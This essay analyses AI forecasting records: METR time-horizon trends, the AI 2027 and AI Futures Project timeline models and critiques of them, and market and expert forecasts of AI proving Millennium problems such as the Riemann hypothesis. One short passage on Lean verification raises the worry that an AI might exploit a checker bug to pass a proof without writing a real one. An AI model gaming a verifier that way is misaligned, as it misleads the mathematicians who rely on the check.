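The revenue error was mostly a wrong value, because forecasters used a growth model that fit the case but set the growth rate too low. The error on the weapons rating, if there was one, was a wrong weight. The rating may also be the wrong measure of danger, because it records OpenAI's judgment about its own models. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with models from the summer of 2025 did no better than novices with only the internet.

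The measure of public concern also looks wrong. A person can be very worried about AI and still name inflation or immigration as the country's most important problem, so the low figure shows only that AI had not displaced those issues.

The Olympiad forecasts are harder to classify, because a contest records the probability a forecaster gives an outcome but not the hypotheses behind it. One superforecaster could have arrived at 2.3% by considering a general language model that reasons at length and judging it unlikely to succeed by 2025, which would mean the correct hypothesis was considered but given the wrong weight. Another could have submitted the same number after imagining only specialized theorem-proving programs and judging them too slow, in which case the correct hypothesis was missing.

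Written reasons can show whether a forecaster missed a hypothesis or gave it too little weight. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he was still somewhat skeptical that models like GPT would scale up to general intelligence, though less so than before the MATH result. He had considered that larger language models might go much further but doubted it, so at least part of his error was giving that possibility too little weight.

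## Time horizon forecasts and the choice of curve

Three years after expressing these doubts about language models, Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Their supporting forecast relied heavily on a measure that METR, the research group that ran the trial with experienced programmers, had published two weeks earlier.

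Most benchmarks have a top score, and a trend stops being informative as models approach it, as happened with MMLU. METR's time horizon measure has no top score, so a forecaster can extend its trend as far as she likes, but she has to choose a curve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

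$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, which the *AI 2027* forecasters used, is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the paper appeared, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its $\beta$ was about 1.

People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The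 comparison is with someone like a new contractor, who knows nothing about the project. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

### Faster growth from 2024

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That average combines slow early growth with much faster later growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, gives doubling times for three periods.

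| Models released since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Yearly growth at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | ×17 |

The change coincided with the first reasoning models. Developers train these largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct attempts. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, Nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous blogger who criticized Bio Anchors, points to a change at about the same time in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model's ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024.

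Such training could lengthen horizons so much because errors compound over the steps of a task. If an agent has a chance $e$ of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to 50% at about $0.69/e$ steps. Cutting $e$ from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon, from about 69 steps to 138. An agent can lower its rate of fatal mistakes by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and repairing the ones it makes.

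Nobody forecast the change in METR's trend before it happened, because METR published the trend only afterward. Forecasters could still disagree about how long the faster pace would last. Kwa and colleagues allowed for both a lasting speed-up and a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had thought that companies might scale up reinforcement learning enough to reach eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. He had correctly identified reinforcement learning as a possible cause of faster progress but overestimated how quickly it would lengthen horizons.

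*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can easily multiply its spending on reinforcement learning by ten when that spending is 1% of the budget, but not when it is half.

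Some of the steepening may also come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so steady progress would have looked like a sudden acceleration during that period. But growth stayed fast beyond 30 minutes, so the flat stretch can't explain all of the steepening.

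### The latest measurements

| Model | First METR estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

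The horizons in the table use the revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. The intervals widen toward the bottom because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 was at horizons between one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

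METR released an update that November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

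### Two curves that start alike

Suppose a horizon doubles in four months. If each later doubling also takes four months, growth is exponential, and ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, growth is superexponential, meaning faster than any exponential. With a first doubling time $T$ and a reduction of $\alpha$ per doubling, $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

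With $T$ at 4 months and $\alpha$ at 0.1, ten doublings take 26 months. As the number of doublings $n$ grows, the total time approaches $T/\alpha$, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon grows without bound as month 40 approaches, and the formula gives no meaningful value after that.

| Months elapsed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
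|---|---|---|
| 6 | ×2.8 | ×2.9 |
| 12 | ×8 | ×10 |
| 16 | ×16 | ×29 |
| 24 | ×64 | ×415 |
| 36 | ×512 | ×3.8 million |
| 40 | ×1,024 | No bound |

Four doublings take 16 months on the first curve and 13.8 months on the second. At month 16 the curves differ by a factor of 1.8. The upper limit of the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so a single measurement that uncertain could not distinguish the two curves.

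The problem is harder in practice because the forecaster has to estimate the doubling time from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 3.4 months completes four doublings at the same time as the accelerating curve, and the two stay within about three weeks of each other until then. But the exponential takes 34 months to complete ten doublings, while the accelerating curve takes 26, and the exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date.

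METR chose the exponential because it fitted the data from models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth showed no sign of slowing. It added that small differences in early data can give very different ceilings for such a curve. These are good reasons to summarize past growth with an exponential, but they can't show which curve the next ten doublings will follow.

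### The AI 2027 timelines model

In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that could do an AI company's programming about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people. They started from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight, 40% or a little more each, to a constant doubling time and to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last. They then calculated when the horizon would reach the level they thought a superhuman coder would need.

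They disagreed widely about that level, which Jurkovic set at a month and a half of human work and Lifland at ten years. The table shows how much this disagreement changes the forecast on each curve, assuming 167 working hours per month and leaving out the extra speed-up that their model added for AI's help with research.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
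|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

An 80-fold difference in the requirement moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve and by about eight months on the accelerating one. On the accelerating curve, the date depends less on the requirement and more on an assumed rate of acceleration that nobody had measured.

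They preferred a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". They estimated when AI would reach a very high score on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, then continued the horizon trend from there to a lower threshold. Finally, they added time for the remaining differences between benchmark tasks and real work. In the median case, horizon growth took about 18 months and the remaining gaps about 24.

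### What titotal objected to

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both methods. Titotal noticed that the accelerating curve becomes infinite after $T/\alpha$, or 45 months with the authors' numbers, regardless of the starting horizon. A reader who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median date of 2035 and a most common date in 2026. The authors had also fixed $\alpha$ at 10% instead of giving it a range. At 5%, the curve would have become infinite after 90 months.

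Titotal then tested the model by running it backward. Its formula for AI's help with research implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. For the second method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had entered themselves instead. They had also widely shared a graph on which new AI models seemed to confirm the prediction, but the graph did not come from the forecasting model.

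titotal's best evidence on the choice of curve is a pair of fits to METR's data. One used the forecast's accelerating curve, and the other used a gentler curve that titotal made up. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted the 11 data points almost equally well. By 2030, the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months. Among other curves with a plausible rationale, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

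Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. They accepted that the graph was misleading, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They kept the accelerating curve, which Lifland considered 45% likely, mainly because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said someone who ruled out acceleration should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. They argued that a forecast has to include important factors even where data are lacking, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available.

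Titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans robust to extreme uncertainty. The authors have a point that a plain exponential is also a judgment about the future. But a simulation with many inputs looks well supported by evidence, and this one was not, since its most influential input was a guess about the shape of a curve. By the time of the exchange, Lifland had revised the model, and its medians had moved to 2029 and 2030.

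### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, published a new model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then the judgment involved in choosing research directions, after which progress accelerates much further. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach the Automated Coder.

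The choice of required horizon still affected the forecast date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's revised tasks. He had also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the required horizon alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling.

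By August the group was unsure that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Uplift is 1 when AI makes no difference, so in the simple version of the method the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $U_0$ now, its excess doubles every $D$ months, and an Automated Coder needs $U_{AC}$, the wait is

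$$D \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give a wait of about 21 months, until the middle of 2028. A required uplift is easier to judge than a required time horizon, but the present uplift is less certain. He treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while answers to an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With his other inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of about 44 months, and a present uplift of 4 gives about 13.

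### Do three agreeing methods count as three?

Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason for more confidence. How much confidence the agreement should add depends on how correlated the methods' errors are, because methods with strongly correlated errors tend to agree even when all of them are wrong. Suppose each method predicts the arrival of the Automated Coder with a typical error of one year. If the errors are independent, the average of the three predictions has a typical error of seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 11 months, which is little better than using one method.

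The three methods are probably highly correlated. Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all of them, and someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 can easily find inputs that lead to that date reasonable. He says he did not work out the results while choosing. But he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the uplift doubling time, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own numbers. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased. All three methods also feed into one model of how research, computing power and automation interact, so an error in that model affects every result.

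The methods use different raw data (METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts), so their agreement has some value, mainly as evidence that Kokotajlo's inputs are consistent with each other. It would have more value if a different person had set each method's inputs without seeing the other results.

### The record up to August 2026

*AI 2027* included enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the prediction, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

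The grade for time horizons depends heavily on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the erroneous graph. The model that titotal criticized had therefore done well so far on this measure. But its curves had not had long to diverge, so this result is weak evidence for the acceleration it assumed.

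Cotra made a shorter-term forecast on January 14, 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. She expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The following month, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true end-of-year figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She gave less weight to the 12-hour estimate than to the model's results on individual tasks, because it had solved 14 of the 19 longest at least once.

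Her error, if METR's longer tasks confirm it, was mostly in the growth rate. She started from the long-run trend and adjusted it upward a little. A five-hour time horizon grows to about 17 hours by the end of the year if it doubles every 196 days, to 32 hours at the 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, and to 77 hours at the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. METR published the 131-day and 89-day figures two weeks after her forecast. All three projections are exponential, so even a forecaster who is sure of the curve's form has to decide which years to fit it to.

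Cotra also gave a more specific reason than Lifland's to expect acceleration. In the full post on Planned Obsolescence, she noted that one person has to fix a bug from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length by splitting them up. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

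Another trend forecast failed even faster. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that models could do without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. But in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

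### The November revision

The AI Futures Project's August forecast lasted less than three months. On November 5, METR released an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes the first reasoning models.

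Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, a factor that high by November had less than a 4% chance. The new estimate also put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group's earlier grading had found AI's help with research well behind it. In August, Kokotajlo had thought it about as likely as not that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors expected one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They defined a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

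They again reported several methods with similar answers. Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. They also kept only the existing model's simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This filtering applies Bayes' rule to simulated futures. It selects the simulated futures that fit best but can't show whether any of them has the right cause, and here it relied on a small tail of the simulations. When they also required an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model's inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

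The new evidence is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If the total acceleration was only 1.3 times and AI caused the same share of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, which would have been much more likely under the model.

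Nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the speed-up. The rate at which ECI scores rose roughly doubled once at each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, in which case AI agents need not have caused the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but a one-time gain from a training method would not compound.

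If METR's central estimate is right, the AI Futures Project included speed-ups of that size in its simulations but gave them too little weight. If Nostalgebraist is right, the August forecast may have been sound and the November revision a mistake. Because of the redactions, outside forecasters have little information for deciding between the two views.

### Horizons on real work

Even a correct curve could give the wrong date for automated research if METR's tasks differ too much from actual research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecast horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend via ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as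 either company's figure. Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

Some of that gap may come from converting ECI scores into horizons far above the range METR could measure well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were shorter than METR's by a factor of only 2 or 3. But he had greatly underestimated horizons on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, expecting them to be about 4 times as long as METR's when they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

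According to Greenblatt's figures, one model's time horizon can differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between easily checked software projects and ordinary company work. If horizons double every four months, this gap equals nearly two years of progress. Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a one-month horizon therefore need to specify which tasks they mean.

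## Forecasts about AI and unsolved mathematics

Greenblatt found that AI could complete by far the longest tasks when the results were easy to check. Mathematical proofs are easy to check because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable language. In 2026 AI systems solved many problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and one system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems. Forecasters had made numerical forecasts about several of these results the year before.

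Many of their questions concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Grigori Perelman proved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003, and the other six were still open at the end of 2025. The Navier–Stokes problem is about the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some simple exceptions, has real part ½. Mathematicians use the zeta function to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

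### The odds in late 2025

By November 2025, 230 people had answered the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and their combined forecast was 38%. The page also showed three related forecasts of dates.

| Metaculus question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the next Millennium Prize problem be solved? | September 2031 | October 2028 to February 2036 | 61 |
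| When will an AI, working independently, solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal? | June 2035 | Before 2030 to March 2044 | 20 |
| When will the Riemann hypothesis be solved? | December 2059 | Not shown | 21 |

Early in 2025, the Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2033 from 14 forecasters. The median moved later by a year and a half during the year in which AI won Olympiad gold, but with so few forecasters, six newcomers could have caused the change.

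These medians give a rough idea of how surprised forecasters should have been by an early result. If the chance of a solution is the same every year and the median wait is $m$ years, the chance of a solution within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

Assuming a constant rate, a median wait of 34 years for the Riemann hypothesis gives about a 2% chance of a proof within a year. For the next Millennium problem, a median wait of 5.8 years gives about a 9% chance within ten months. Using the lower quartile of October 2028 instead of the median gives 8%, so the constant-rate assumption matters little here.

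On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price serves as a probability. In October 2025, the 20 traders on *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 3% to a proof mostly by AI, 8% to a collaboration between humans and AI, 3% to humans alone and 86% to no proof. *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in December 2025, with 25 traders.

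These markets were too thin for their prices to mean much. Traders in the first had exchanged 363 units of play money, and Manifold offered newcomers 1,000, so one new user could have bet more than all earlier traders combined. Prices for similar questions also differed. In July 2025, 46 traders in Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of a solution in 2025 to 2029 at 55%, while 53 traders in a second Manifold market with the same title put it at 31%. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which had 173 traders, also stood at 31%. By April 2026, 24 traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of success before 2027 at 29%. They also gave 68% for success before 2032 but only 66% for success before 2033, which is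 inconsistent because the later deadline includes the earlier one.

In June 2026, a Manifold market with 85 forecasters put the chance of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 at 41.9%, according to Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices. Assuming a constant rate, that implies about a 3% chance by the end of 2026.

### Experts and the two-year rule

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other two groups largely agreed. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

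These answers partly depend on how fast the Clay Institute works. A problem counted as solved only when the institute said so, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of this rule. His forecast for 2030 was 40%. The median expert probably gave the rule less weight, since anyone who thought it decisive would have answered well below 10% for 2027. But some panelists thought it made a recognized solution almost impossible even by 2030, so their low numbers are little evidence of what they expected of AI.

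### The results of 2026

At the start of 2026, AI was useful to research mathematicians but had not settled a famous problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes First Proof, a February challenge in which AI models had a week to answer ten research-level questions unlikely to be in their training data. They solved more than half. On May 20 OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In July several AI systems earned all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Cotra on Planned Obsolescence (2026). The gold-medal systems of 2025 had all failed on the hardest problem.

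On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026. Häggström, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), recalls describing the release the next day as arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) counts solutions or progress on 372 problems and attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model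 therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these problems, which human experts had left open. One manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through that proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge released his proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. He says in his announcement that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. His timeline begins with one of OpenAI's results of October 6 and ends less than six weeks later, on November 16. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic team had asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude soon gave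 up and, according to Scientific American, turned to a related question, raising the proven minimum share of zeros with real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%.

### What a Lean proof is

Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of a traditional paper. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013. Someone writing a Lean proof states a theorem in Lean's language and derives it from axioms and earlier theorems. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before it, so people can know that the proof is valid without understanding it.

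The code might still prove something other than the intended theorem, or a bug in the kernel might let a false step through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both risks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on three standard axioms.

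One reason mathematicians used so many checkers was that some people had begun to worry that an AI might find it easier to exploit a bug in Lean than to write a real proof. Breitner (2026) recalls this worry in *Riemann con leche*, but he had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

The Clay Institute calls the proof historic but is withholding the prize. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute says mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. The Manifold market on a proof by 2028 also has an extra condition, publication in a prestigious journal, so if the journals are slow, it could resolve as "no proof" more than a year after the proof appeared. The market on OpenAI should resolve as "no" because Anthropic's mathematician published first. Its low price therefore favored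 the correct outcome, but anyone who read it as a general forecast about AI would have been badly misled.

### Forecasts on the eve of the proof

Forecasters had moved their dates earlier before November, but not nearly far enough. The median on a separate Metaculus question about the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters do not keep their answers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Williams reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

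Claude was also wrong, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and describing anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. A median date of 2035 implies a little under 1% for a window of that length, so Claude had dismissed a figure close to the human forecast. It later recognized that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, because people are more likely to ask about a proof when they have just heard of one.

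### Why Olympiad gold did not persuade them

LEAP's panelists answered after the 2025 Olympiad, so they already knew about the gold medals. Many doubted that the result was much evidence of AI's ability to do research. A mathematician on the panel pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved. Panelists also noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

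Others thought AI could apply known techniques but not invent the concepts a Millennium problem would need. Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like the second. He calls his argument a descendant of one that Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, and says it draws on an astounding amount of existing mathematics. Mathematicians have only begun to study the proof, so it is too early to say how many of its ideas are new. But a forecaster who thought AI was poor at inventing concepts could still have allowed for a proof that joined existing ones.

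Reinforcement learning needs tasks with a reward, and a few panelists doubted that developers could create suitable tasks beyond the level of human experts. Panelists with high forecasts stressed that mathematics is verifiable, which partly answers this doubt. A proof checker can grade a proof of a theorem that no human has proved, so nobody needs to know the solution in advance.

Many low forecasts also relied on the past rate of progress, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate is a sensible starting point for forecasting what human mathematicians will do, but the question was about AI.

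The best clue available was a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI solved 20 months after his remark. Mayland calls the remark the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, which was about twice the panel's median. Most panelists with low forecasts did not mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

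### Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026, along with the time horizon forecast described earlier, Cotra named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. Each of five categories had an easier task, which she gave about an 80% chance, and a harder one, which she gave about 20%. She scored them as of August 13, with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
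|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent 4-minute film from a short prompt | Close | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
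| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or a very good visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

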